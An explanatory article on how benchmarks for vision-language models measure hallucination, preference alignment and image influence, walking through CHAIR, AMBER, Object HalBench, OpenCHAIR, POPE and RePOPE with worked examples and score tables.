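# How benchmarks for vision-language models measure hallucination, preference alignment and modality influence

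## What a vision-language model does and what the three measurements ask

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a photograph, it can write a caption in response to the instruction "Describe this image" or answer a question about the photograph. Researchers call the second task visual question answering. Vision-language models are also used to explain charts, describe surroundings to blind people and comment on medical scans.

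Researchers compare these models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed collection of inputs, here images with questions or instructions, plus a rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Three properties of the answers have benchmarks of their own:

- hallucination: whether an answer states things about the image that the image does not support;
- preference alignment: whether people prefer the model's answers to other answers;
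- modality influence: how far the image, and how far the text, produced the answer (a modality is a kind of input).

An ideal answer would invent nothing, please its reader and rely on the picture wherever the question requires it. But an answer can meet one of these standards and fail another, largely because of how the models work.

### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. To handle pictures as well, it needs them as vectors. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) therefore divides the usual design into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them.

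*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how Gemma 3, a family of Google models with downloadable weights, turns an image into visual tokens. The encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, and computes a vector for each patch. Averaging neighbouring vectors then shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, and a linear projection (multiplication by a learned matrix) brings the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses. These 256 vectors are the visual tokens, and each summarises an area of 56 by 56 pixels.

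In Qwen 2.5 VL, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the projected vectors enter the language model's context like any other token vectors, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes. The language model then processes the picture and prompt as one sequence.

Other models vary this scheme. Qwen3-VL (Qwen, 2025) merges each 2 by 2 block of encoder vectors into one visual token, and also adds vectors from inside the encoder to the first three layers of the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models that resize each image to fit an upper limit on visual tokens, which ranges from 70 to 1,120. With an illustrative limit of 10 tokens, a wide image shrinks to 96 by 192 pixels. The encoder processes it as 72 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and pooling these in blocks of 3 by 3 leaves 8 tokens. One Gemma 4 model, the 12B, has no separate encoder and uses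 a single matrix multiplication to turn raw pixel patches into vectors. Some other designs keep the visual tokens out of the text sequence and let the language model use them through additional layers, an approach Vo calls cross-attention.

Each of these steps can lose detail. If the resizing blurs a small object beyond recognition, the language model cannot recover it. An invented object in the final text may therefore come from the encoder, the connection or the language model, and a benchmark that scores only the text cannot distinguish between these sources.

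### Why a fluent answer need not depend on the image

Vo treats the probability of a whole answer as the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a picture with the visual tokens $V$, this gives:

$$P(abc \mid V) = P(a \mid V) \times P(b \mid a, V) \times P(c \mid a, b, V)$$

Each factor depends on the picture and on the text so far, which in practice includes the prompt. The formula doesn't fix how much either counts. If the picture changed none of the probabilities, the model would be an ordinary text model, and those write good sentences. For example, "kettle" is a reasonable guess for the next word after "On the kitchen counter there is a", even without a picture.

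Training usually starts from such a text model. For Qwen3-VL, Qwen first trained only the connecting part, on about 67 billion tokens, and kept the encoder and the language model frozen. Later stages train everything together, but by then the language model has already learned strong patterns in which words follow which. A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that is usual in the training data, whatever the image shows. *NOBODY Was There* (2026), a study of descriptions that mention absent people, attributes some invented objects to this tendency. It explains that when two objects often appear together in the training text, a model that mentions one tends to mention the other.

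The image-and-text training data correct this less than one might expect. Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, point out that some of the training questions can be answered from common sense alone. They also measured how much the image helps with each word of the training answers by computing the loss of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, once with the real image and once with a blurred one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct word. The real image lowered the loss for "white" by 3.59, which makes the word about 36 times as probable. It lowered the loss for "the" by only 0.03, which makes the word about 3 percent more probable. Standard training gives both words the same weight, so a model can reduce much of its loss by getting better at predicting text.

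Having many visual tokens also does not guarantee that the image influences the answer. Visual tokens often far outnumber the prompt's tokens, sometimes by a factor of 20 according to *AdaptVision* (2025). Yet *Look on Demand* (2026) examined the scores that Qwen3-VL-8B computes for attention, the operation by which a model weights earlier tokens when it computes the next one. At the first word of an answer, text tokens scored about 2.5 times as high as image tokens on average. This is only suggestive. The scores are taken before the model converts them into weights, so the ratio is not a share of attention. Even a true share would not show how much the answer depends on the image. Measuring that requires changing the image and seeing how the answer changes.

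### Three measurements on one photograph

Take a photograph of a kitchen. A green kettle and a bowl of lemons stand on the counter, and nothing else does. The question is "What is on the kitchen counter?", and two models answer:

- Short answer: "A kettle and a bowl of fruit."
- Long answer: "There is a green kettle next to a bowl of bright yellow lemons, and a toaster stands against the wall."

To measure hallucination, a scorer compares each statement with the picture. The short answer passes, but the long one mentions a toaster that is not there. The hallucination rate depends on the unit being counted. If the unit is the item, the rate is one in three, because the answer mentions a kettle, a bowl of lemons and the toaster. If the unit is the whole answer, the rate is one out of one. CHAIR, an early benchmark for image descriptions, counts invented objects both per object and per sentence.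 The scorer should also record coverage, the share of the image's annotated content that the answer mentions, because a model can avoid most errors by saying very little.

Measuring preference doesn't require a list of the objects in the picture. A person sees the photograph, the question and both answers, and picks one. In an arena, thousands of visitors do this without knowing which models they are comparing. Suppose that seven out of ten people choose the long answer because it names the colour and the fruit and seems carefully written. Some of them may have missed the toaster, while others may have noticed it and still found the answer more useful. The votes don't distinguish between these two groups. They also only rank one answer above the other, so both answers could be bad.

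Such an outcome is possible. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found for text-only models that overall preference scores under-represent factual errors, and that annotators favour answers in an assertive tone. The finding may not carry over fully to vision-language models, since checking an object against the photograph on the screen is easier than checking a historical date. Judge models, which compare answers in place of people, also favour longer answers, according to research reviewed in *NOBODY Was There*. Preference labels can still reflect accuracy if annotators are asked to consider it. The survey by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, describes training sets in which annotators correct the invented parts of an answer and the corrected version becomes the preferred one. Each entry consists of a question, an image, a winning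 answer and a losing answer. This format doesn't record why the winner was preferred, so whether the label reflects accuracy depends on what the annotators were asked to look for. Yu and colleagues list hallucination and alignment with human preference as separate dimensions of evaluation.

Measuring modality influence requires further runs of each model. The tester keeps the question, replaces the photograph with a grey rectangle and asks again. If the first model still writes "A kettle and a bowl of fruit", its correct answer may have come only from learned associations about what kitchens usually contain. The second model is unlikely to produce "green" and "lemons" reliably without the picture, although its toaster may well come from such associations. The tester can also keep the photograph and change the question, for instance to "What is on the counter beside the microwave?", and check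 whether the answer mentions a microwave.

A single number would not convey how the two answers differ on the three measurements. The long answer wins the vote and draws on the image for most of its content, but it contains an invention. The short answer is free of hallucination, though it loses the vote and may not draw on the image at all.

Accuracy alone does not show whether a model used the image. Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* that a model can score well either by using the image or because the text of the question was enough. To separate the two cases, they use a no-image test, which repeats the same questions without the pictures. In *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) address the same problem by pairing a true statement about an image with plausible false ones. Given a picture of a kitchen with a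 kettle but no coffee machine, a model might accept "There is a kettle on the counter" and then also accept "There is a coffee machine on the counter". Its first judgement was correct, but it is weak evidence that the model used the picture.

The influence test can also miss the picture's contribution to an answer. The picture and the model's habit might each be enough to produce the answer, in which case it stays the same when the picture is removed. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that when an experiment cuts off the model's access to the image while it writes, unchanged accuracy does not show that the image information was absent or unused. Replacing the picture is more informative than removing it. If the new photograph shows a counter with only a laptop on it and the model still reports a kettle and fruit,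 habit has overridden the picture. Low dependence on the image is not a fault when the model answers from an accurate written list. Osaka and colleagues found that a model can do without direct access to the image when the prompt already states the attributes that the question asks about.

### Contradicting the image and contradicting world knowledge

Researchers use "hallucination" for two kinds of error. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) separates faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge about the world. The toaster is a failure of faithfulness. If the long answer had added that lemons grow underground, that would be a failure of factuality, which checking the photograph would not reveal.

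Chen and colleagues further divide faithfulness failures into errors about an object (peaches where the image shows apples), an attribute (colour, shape or material), or the scene, which includes relations such as left and right. Their example of a factual failure is a model that mistakes the Louvre in Paris for the Egyptian pyramids. Faithfulness and factual failures are hard to separate in such a case, because recognising a landmark requires both the picture and some knowledge.

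From here on, hallucination means a failure of faithfulness, where the model says something about the image that the image does not support. This includes statements that the image neither supports nor contradicts, such as "The kettle was a wedding present", though benchmarks differ in whether they count them.

### Question formats and basic scores

The same kitchen image can be used in four basic formats. In free description, the model describes the image without a fixed answer format, which is close to real use, but a person or a program must then find the claims in the text and check them. A yes/no question, such as "Is there a toaster in the image?", is trivial to score, but it tests only objects that the question writer thought of and puts the word "toaster" into the prompt. Multiple choice gives the model a list (kettle, toaster, blender, microwave) and asks which item is on the counter.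 It is also easy to score, but the model can make only the mistakes on the list. In pairwise comparison, a person or a judge model sees two answers and chooses one. Open questions like the one about the counter fall between free description and the closed formats.

The usual score for multiple choice is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Yes/no tests also use three other scores, calculated from four counts, with "yes" as the positive answer. True positives (TP) are correct yes answers, false positives (FP) are wrong yes answers, true negatives (TN) are correct no answers and false negatives (FN) are wrong no answers. Suppose a tester asks about ten objects in the kitchen, five present and five absent. One model answers yes for four of the present objects and two of the absent ones. Another answers yes for all ten.

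| Score | Formula | First model | Always yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 7/10 = 0.70 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Precision is the score most closely related to hallucination. The first model said that six objects were present, but two of them were not. Recall is the share of the present objects that the model acknowledged. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high. However, as the last column shows, a model that ignores the picture and always says yes still reaches an F1 of 0.67, not far below that of a model that gets seven out of ten answers right. The yes-rate, the share of questions that a model answers with yes, should therefore be reported alongside F1.

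All these scores need to be compared with the chance level, which is the average score from blind guessing. It is 50 percent for yes/no questions with as many yes as no answers, and 25 percent for multiple choice with four options, so an accuracy of 55 percent is barely above chance in the first format but well above it in the second. In a pairwise comparison, two equally good models should each win half the votes. An uneven distribution of answers raises the baseline. For example, if 70 percent of the correct answers are yes, a model that always says yes scores 70 percent. Free description has no obvious chance level.

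A model without the image can still beat chance by using the question and general knowledge. If asked whether a kitchen contains a sink, it can say yes and will usually be right. Accuracy without the image therefore measures how well the model can answer from the questions alone, while chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

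## Counting invented objects in image descriptions

One way to score a free description is to count the objects in it that the image does not show. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a metric for this, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). Earlier metrics compared a model's wording with human-written captions and did not reliably penalize invented objects. One model described a photograph without a bench as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", and another wrote nearly the same caption but left out the bench. CIDEr, a common wording metric, gave the caption with the bench 0.87 and the correct one 0.54.

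### How CHAIR scores a caption

CHAIR uses photographs from COCO, a Microsoft dataset of everyday scenes. Annotators outlined the objects in these photographs that belong to 80 categories, such as person, dog and dining table, and other people wrote captions for the same photographs. The scoring has four steps:

1. The model describes the image.
2. A program splits the description into words, turns plurals into singulars and looks up each word in a list of synonyms for the 80 categories. "Player", for instance, becomes "person". The program treats compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog, and it ignores every word that matches no category.
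3. The program lists the objects that the image really contains. It combines the outlined objects with those that the human captions mention.
4. Any object that is in the model's description but not on this list counts as hallucinated.

The third step needs both the object outlines and the human-written captions, because Rohrbach and colleagues found that either source alone produced hallucination rates that were too high. COCO's annotators outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, while caption writers call both "table". Caption writers also leave out many visible objects.

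CHAIR then gives two rates, one per object mention and one per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects (person, cell phone, bench), one of them invented, so its per-object rate is 1/3 and its per-sentence rate is 1. In 2018 a caption was a single sentence. Models now write paragraphs, and most papers use the per-sentence formula for the share of complete descriptions with at least one invented object, though the wording varies. *Look Carefully* (2026) refers to captions in its text and to sentences in its formula. If a description has five sentences and one invented object, the rate is 100 percent per caption but 20 percent per sentence. Below, "per-caption rate" means the share of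 complete descriptions with at least one invented object.

The models of 2018 invented an object in 7.4 to 17.7 percent of their captions on a standard COCO test set. Training a model to score well on CIDEr often made this worse. Such training raised one model's CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but it also raised the share of captions with an invented object from 8.4 to 13.6 percent.

### A short caption against a long one

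Suppose the annotations for a street scene list 12 objects. A short caption names 4 objects, all real. A long caption names 10, including 9 real objects and an invented bicycle.

| Score | Short caption | Long caption | Better caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-object rate (CHAIRi) | 0/4 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% | Short |
| Per-caption rate (CHAIRs) | 0/1 = 0% | 1/1 = 100% | Short |
| Coverage | 4/12 = 33% | 9/12 = 75% | Long |

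The short caption does better on both CHAIR rates, although it leaves out two thirds of the scene. Which caption is more useful depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired people preferred correctness and others preferred coverage.

A combined score has to fix this preference in advance. *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* (2025) bases its combined score on $F_\beta$, a general form of the F1 score. With precision $P$ (here, one minus the per-object rate) and recall $R$ (here, coverage), it is

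$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \times R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

With β = 1, the long caption scores 0.82 and the short one 0.50. With β = 0.2, which gives precision much more weight, the short caption scores higher, at 0.93 to 0.89.

Longer descriptions also raise the per-caption rate, even when the model is equally reliable per object. Suppose each object a model names has a 5 percent chance of being invented, independently of the others. A description that names 4 objects then has a 19 percent chance of containing at least one invented object (1 − 0.95⁴). The chance is 40 percent with 10 objects and 64 percent with 20.

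### AMBER: coverage, typical errors and yes/no questions

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that reports coverage alongside the hallucination rates. Its 1,004 images come from Unsplash, a site with free photographs, and from the COCO test set, whose annotations are not public. Annotators listed all visible objects in each image, including background such as the floor. The resulting vocabulary has 337 objects, about four times as many as COCO's. For each image, the annotators also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate.

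In the free-description part, the prompt is "Describe this image." A language toolkit extracts the nouns from the answer and keeps those in the benchmark's vocabulary. Let $M$ be the objects that remain, $A$ the annotated objects and $H$ the likely inventions. The benchmark computes three shares for each answer:

$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|M \cap A|}{|M|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|M \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

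A fourth score, Hal, is 1 if the answer contains any hallucinated object and 0 otherwise. AMBER averages each of the four scores over all images, whereas the original CHAIR formula pools the objects from all captions. In the street example, the two captions have an average rate of 5 percent, but pooling their objects gives 1 hallucinated object out of 14, or 7 percent.

Cog, short for cognition, is meant to show whether a model's inventions resemble associations that people would make. It divides the number of invented objects on the annotators' lists by all objects the answer mentions, so a model that invents few objects also has a low Cog. The ratio of Cog to CHAIR gives a better idea of what share of the inventions are typical. LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR of 7.8 percent and a Cog of 4.2 percent, so roughly half of its inventions were on the lists. For MiniGPT-4, another early open model, CHAIR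 was 13.6 percent and Cog 11.3 percent, so the share was more than four fifths.

The second part of AMBER consists of 14,216 yes/no questions about the same images. They ask whether an object exists, about its attributes (state, number and action) and whether two objects touch each other. POPE, a better-known yes/no benchmark, asks only about existence. AMBER also computes precision and recall with "no" as the positive answer, so recall is the share of false suggestions that the model rejects. The combined score, in percent, is

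$$\text{AMBER Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - \text{CHAIR} + \text{F1})$$

OpenAI's GPT-4V ranked first among nine models in 2023, with a CHAIR of 4.6 percent and an F1 of 87.4, which give a combined score of (100 − 4.6 + 87.4)/2 = 91.4. The formula leaves out coverage. CHAIR has little effect on the ranking because it ranged only from 4.6 to 21.6 percent across the nine models, while F1 ranged from 18.9 to 87.4. Ranking the models by F1 alone gives the same order as the combined score.

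### Object HalBench: CHAIR for detailed descriptions

Object HalBench applies CHAIR to detailed descriptions. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, drew 300 random images from COCO's validation set and used eight different prompts, such as "Provide a thorough description of the given image," to make the results more stable. ChatGPT extracts the objects from each answer. The team found that it missed fewer objects and made fewer false matches than exact word matching. The score still counts only COCO objects.

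The response-level rate also differs from CHAIR's per-caption rate in its denominator, which excludes answers that mention no COCO object. If 30 of 300 answers contain an invented object and 20 mention no COCO object, the rate is 30/280, or 10.7 percent, instead of 10 percent. This keeps evasive answers from improving the score, which they would do under CHAIR's formula.

In 2023, LLaVA-1.5 invented objects in 46.3 percent of its responses and GPT-4V in 13.6 percent. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models on preference pairs and gave extra weight to words for which a model seemed to use the image too little. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, the share of responses with invented objects fell from 43.2 to 16.7 percent after this training, and the share of mentioned objects that were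 invented fell from 12.2 to 5.6 percent.

### Longer descriptions contain more errors

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting off the same answers at different points. When they kept more of each answer, coverage and the share of answers with a hallucination both rose, as follows from the arithmetic above. But in the four models they examined more closely, invented objects were concentrated in the middle and later parts of the answers. The error rate per object therefore probably rises with length too, contrary to the assumption in the example.

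The effect can reverse a comparison between models. On AMBER, GPT-4V had a lower per-object rate than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5 percent) and much better coverage (67.1 against 49.4). Yet 30.7 percent of GPT-4V's descriptions contained an invented object, against 23.6 percent of Qwen-VL's, so Qwen-VL looks better on that score alone.

Teaching a model to write more can also increase its errors. Yu and colleagues trained their RLHF-V model, which already had a low hallucination rate, on 1,200 long descriptions written by GPT-4V. It then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, and human annotators found object errors in 45.2 percent of its responses, up from 21.9 percent. The team thinks the model learned to give more detail than it could accurately perceive.

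Conversely, a method can improve its CHAIR score by making descriptions less complete. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, therefore report coverage, which they call recall, next to both CHAIR rates. They compared methods that change how a finished model generates text, without further training. SPIN weakens the parts of the attention mechanism that make little use of the image. PAI strengthens attention to the image and subtracts predictions that the model makes without it. VDD-None only does such a subtraction. BRACS, the team's own method, intervenes only when attention to the image falls below a threshold. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent, were:

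| Method | Per-caption rate | Per-object rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 47.8 | 13.0 | 78.9 |
| SPIN | 43.2 | 14.4 | 73.7 |
| PAI | 44.3 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| VDD-None | 56.8 | 16.6 | 81.8 |
| BRACS | 40.0 | 10.9 | 77.3 |

SPIN lowered the per-caption rate by 4.6 points, but coverage fell by 5.3 points and the per-object rate rose. This suggests that the descriptions became sparser rather than more accurate. SPIN did better on a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, where the per-caption rate fell from 46.6 to 31.0 percent and the per-object rate from 12.5 to 8.7 percent, while coverage dropped by only about 3 points. With BRACS, coverage fell in four of six tests, by at most 1.6 points, although the team writes that BRACS improves both rates without losing recall.

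*MINT* (2025) also found that PAI reduced hallucinations but also reduced what the model perceived. Other papers don't report enough to check for this loss. Zhang and colleagues, for example, report three of AMBER's four free-description scores but leave out coverage. Their training lowered the share of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's descriptions that contained an invented object from 44.4 to 14.7 percent, but part of that drop could come from shorter descriptions. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports coverage for five open models, and its method maintained or raised it on most of them.

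### Errors that an object list misses

The 80 COCO categories include neither kettles nor lemons. CHAIR therefore counts only two of the three items in the long answer about the kitchen, the bowl and the invented toaster, and gives a per-object rate of one half instead of one third. If the model had invented a kettle instead of a toaster, CHAIR would not have counted it.

The synonym list hides further errors. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that calls a goose a duck. CHAIR turns both words into "bird" and finds no error. It also finds no error if the image shows a child playing the drums and the caption reads "A man playing the guitar", because the list treats "man" and "child" as synonyms of "person" and doesn't include "guitar".

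A larger vocabulary does not prevent all mistakes in extracting objects. Wang and colleagues report that AMBER's toolkit may mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit. It may also split "water bottle" into two words and count "water" as an invented object.

Missing annotations have the opposite effect, causing correct statements to be counted as errors. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) uses only COCO's outlined objects as ground truth and leaves out the human captions. A model that correctly mentions a coffee table can then be penalized for hallucinating a dining table. Rohrbach and colleagues had combined the two sources to avoid this problem.

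CHAIR's most serious gap is that it checks only whether objects exist. If an image shows a green kettle on the counter, a caption describing a red kettle on the floor still gets a perfect score. When annotators corrected a model's answers for Yu and colleagues, only 41.2 percent of the corrections concerned objects. The rest concerned positions (20.3 percent), numbers (16.5), attributes (10.0), actions (5.3) and other matters. An object count would have missed more than half of these errors, though the proportions might differ for other models.

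The same study shows how this can change a ranking. LRV, whose developers limited the length of its responses, had a response-level hallucination rate of 32.3 percent on Object HalBench, compared with 46.3 percent for LLaVA-1.5. Human annotators looked for all types of hallucination in 146 answers, some to short questions and some to requests for a description. They found errors in 82.9 percent of LRV's answers and 61.0 percent of LLaVA-1.5's. The two tests used partly different prompts, so the error types that Object HalBench doesn't count may not explain the whole reversal.

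AMBER tests attributes and relations, but only with yes/no questions, because its developers could not rely on a model to mention them unprompted. Existence was again the easiest category. Qwen-VL reached an F1 of 91.0 percent on existence, 81.4 on attributes and 61.6 on relations. To find errors in attributes and relations in free text, a benchmark has to check each claim in the answer separately.

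### OpenCHAIR and other open-vocabulary scores

Ben-Kish and colleagues replaced the fixed object list with a benchmark called OpenCHAIR. The language model Llama 2 wrote captions in the style of COCO but with more unusual objects, such as a corkscrew or a wheelchair. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then produced a picture for each caption. The team removed the 3 percent of pairs that did not match or were of poor quality, which left about 5,000. These contain about 2,400 types of object, more than half of which appear at most three times.

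The scoring also works without a synonym list. A parser extracts the concrete objects from the tested model's description. For each object, a language model receives the original caption and judges whether an image with that caption contains the object. The hallucination rate is the share of objects that get a "no". In the example with the drums, the language model answers "no" for both the man and the guitar. In their 2025 survey, Chen and colleagues describe this flexible matching and the wider range of objects as the main changes from CHAIR.

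Ben-Kish and colleagues tested the scoring by checking over 400 objects by hand for each benchmark, using captions from four models. They report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on real objects and accuracy on invented ones, because real objects are far more common. OpenCHAIR reached 93.0 to 94.5 percent and CHAIR 77.4 to 89.9 percent. They judged each benchmark on its own images, so the comparison is not exact.

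OpenCHAIR also has a problem with missing annotations. The image generator may add a tree that the original caption does not mention, and a model that correctly reports the tree then seems to hallucinate. To address this, *AdaIAT* (2026) uses a version of the scoring that lets the language model label objects as uncertain and leaves them out of both the hallucination count and the total. If a description names 10 objects, of which 1 is hallucinated and 2 are uncertain, the rate is 1/8. The original formula would give between 1/10 and 3/10, depending on how the language model judged the two uncertain objects. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though both are called OpenCHAIR.

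*OVFact* (Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues, 2025) checks the image directly instead of a caption, using models that locate named objects along with other verification tools. The method needs no human annotations, so it suits long descriptions of new images, and Wysoczańska and colleagues found that it agreed better with human judgements. However, if the locating model overlooks an object, the method may count that object as invented.

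### Why scores from different papers rarely match

Papers that report CHAIR often use different settings. Jana and colleagues use the prompt "Describe this image in detail." and stop the model after 140 tokens. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses "Please help me describe the image in detail." and allows 512 tokens. Since later parts of a description contain more errors, the higher limit alone can raise a model's hallucination rate.

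The way a model chooses words also affects the rate. Jana and colleagues measured a per-caption rate of 47.8 percent when LLaVA-1.5-7B always picked the most probable next token, and 56.6 percent when it drew at random from the more probable tokens. This 8.8-point difference is larger than BRACS's improvement in the table above.

The papers also use different images. *Look Carefully* and Jana and colleagues each draw 500 random images from COCO's 2014 validation set, while *Exposing Hallucinations To Suppress Them* reuses the 500 images of an earlier paper. With 500 images and a per-caption rate of 48 percent, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 4.4 points, so two papers with separate samples could differ by 6 points on the same model by chance alone. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because all methods describe the same images.

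Published Object HalBench results for the same model can differ widely. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, Yu and colleagues report a response-level rate of 46.3 percent and a per-object rate of 22.6 percent, while Zhang and colleagues list 51.0 and 13.7 percent. A different sample of images is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues' response-level rate is higher but their per-object rate is much lower.

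*YARD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower per-caption rates, 19.7 to 28.7 percent, for several variants of a decoding method. The large gap between these rates and the 40 to 57 percent that Jana and colleagues measured on LLaVA-1.5-7B could come from a better method, but it could also come from a different model or shorter descriptions. Many of the papers from 2025 and 2026 still test their methods on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, so their scores are weak evidence of how often the strongest current models invent objects.

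## Yes/no questions about what an image contains

Scoring yes/no answers doesn't require searching free text for objects. POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is the best-known benchmark that uses yes/no questions. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because CHAIR scores depended heavily on the prompt. For LLaVA, an early open model, the share of mentioned objects that were not in the image rose from 10.5 percent when the prompt requested "a short caption" to 18.8 percent when it requested "a brief description".

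### How POPE chooses its questions

POPE uses 500 COCO photographs with several annotated objects each. For every photograph it has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three are about annotated objects, so the correct answer is yes. The other three are about COCO categories that the annotators did not mark, so the correct answer is no. There are three versions of the benchmark, which share the photographs and the yes questions but differ in how they pick the absent objects:

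- Random: any three absent objects.
- Popular: the three absent objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- Adversarial: the three absent objects that most often appear together with the objects in the photograph.

For an image of a kitchen with an oven and a bowl, the random set might include a question about a giraffe, the popular set one about a person, and the adversarial set one about a refrigerator. Each set has 1,500 questions whose correct answer is yes and 1,500 whose correct answer is no.

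The adversarial set is the hardest because models tend to invent the objects it asks about. In four models' descriptions of photographs with a dining table, Li and colleagues found that 56 to 66 percent of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with a dining table in COCO. A model that guesses from the scene will correctly say that the giraffe is absent but wrongly say that the refrigerator is present. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models they tested, had an accuracy of 88.7 percent on the random set, 81.4 percent on the popular set and 74.4 percent on the adversarial set. Its recall hardly changed, since the questions whose answer is yes are the same in all three sets, but its precision fell from 85.1 percent on the random set to 67.7 percent on the adversarial set.

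### Why the yes-rate belongs next to F1

On each POPE set, a model that always says yes gets the same scores as in the kitchen example: 50 percent for accuracy and precision, 100 percent for recall and 66.7 percent for F1. MultiModal-GPT, another early model, answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial sets and got exactly these scores. LLaVA had a yes-rate of 99.1 percent on the adversarial set and an F1 of 67.0 percent. A model that flips a coin has the same accuracy as one that always says yes, but an F1 of only 50 percent. F1, which Li and colleagues chose as their main score, therefore favours models that lean towards yes. The yes-rate should be about 50 percent here, so a much higher rate shows this bias.

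The same floor weakens one of the arguments for POPE. To show that POPE is less sensitive to wording than CHAIR, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four versions of the question, and its F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 percent. But LLaVA answered yes to almost every question, so its F1 could not vary much.

The yes-rate is also informative for better models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, tested 17 open models, including InternVL2.5-8B and PaliGemma2-10B. On the adversarial set, these two have nearly the same F1 (85.6 and 85.5 percent) but different yes-rates (57.6 and 41.8 percent). InternVL2.5-8B wrongly confirmed 346 of the 1,500 absent objects, while PaliGemma2-10B confirmed 77. PaliGemma2-10B missed 323 of the objects labelled as present, against 119 for InternVL2.5-8B. Someone mainly worried about hallucination would prefer PaliGemma2-10B, but could not tell this from F1 alone.

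Some models don't always give a clear yes or no. *ReCo* (2025) reports that MiniGPT-4 gave a clear answer to fewer than 30 percent of AMBER's yes/no questions, and that small changes to the scoring script can then change accuracy and F1 considerably. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of the questions clearly and gets 95 percent of those right. Its accuracy is 95 percent if the script drops the unclear answers and 76 percent if it counts them as wrong.

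### RePOPE: the same questions with corrected labels

POPE takes its answers from COCO, and COCO has errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people look at all 500 photographs again and agree on one of three labels for each question: yes, no or ambiguous. The results, in percent, were:

| Old label | Set | Old label correct | Old label wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All three | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
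| No | Random | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| No | Popular | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| No | Adversarial | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| No | Average | 94.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

Most of the wrong "yes" labels came from similar or related objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or parsley labelled as broccoli. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved easily overlooked objects, such as a person behind glass or a strip of carrot in coleslaw. Ambiguous cases depend on definitions, for example whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. RePOPE, the corrected benchmark, reverses the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions.

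These rates make it possible to estimate what a perfect model would score on the old labels. It would get 9.3 percent of the yes questions and 1.7 percent of the no questions "wrong", because the labels are wrong. The ambiguous questions could go either way. If all its answers to them happened to match the old labels, its accuracy would be (90.7 + 98.3)/2 = 94.5 percent. The full range, averaged over the three sets, is:

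| Ambiguous answers that match the old labels | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| Half | 90.0 | 89.3 |
| None | 85.5 | 84.1 |

Ovis2-8B had the highest average accuracy of the 17 models, at 90.5 percent. This is within the range a perfect model would score in, so the old labels leave little room to measure further progress.

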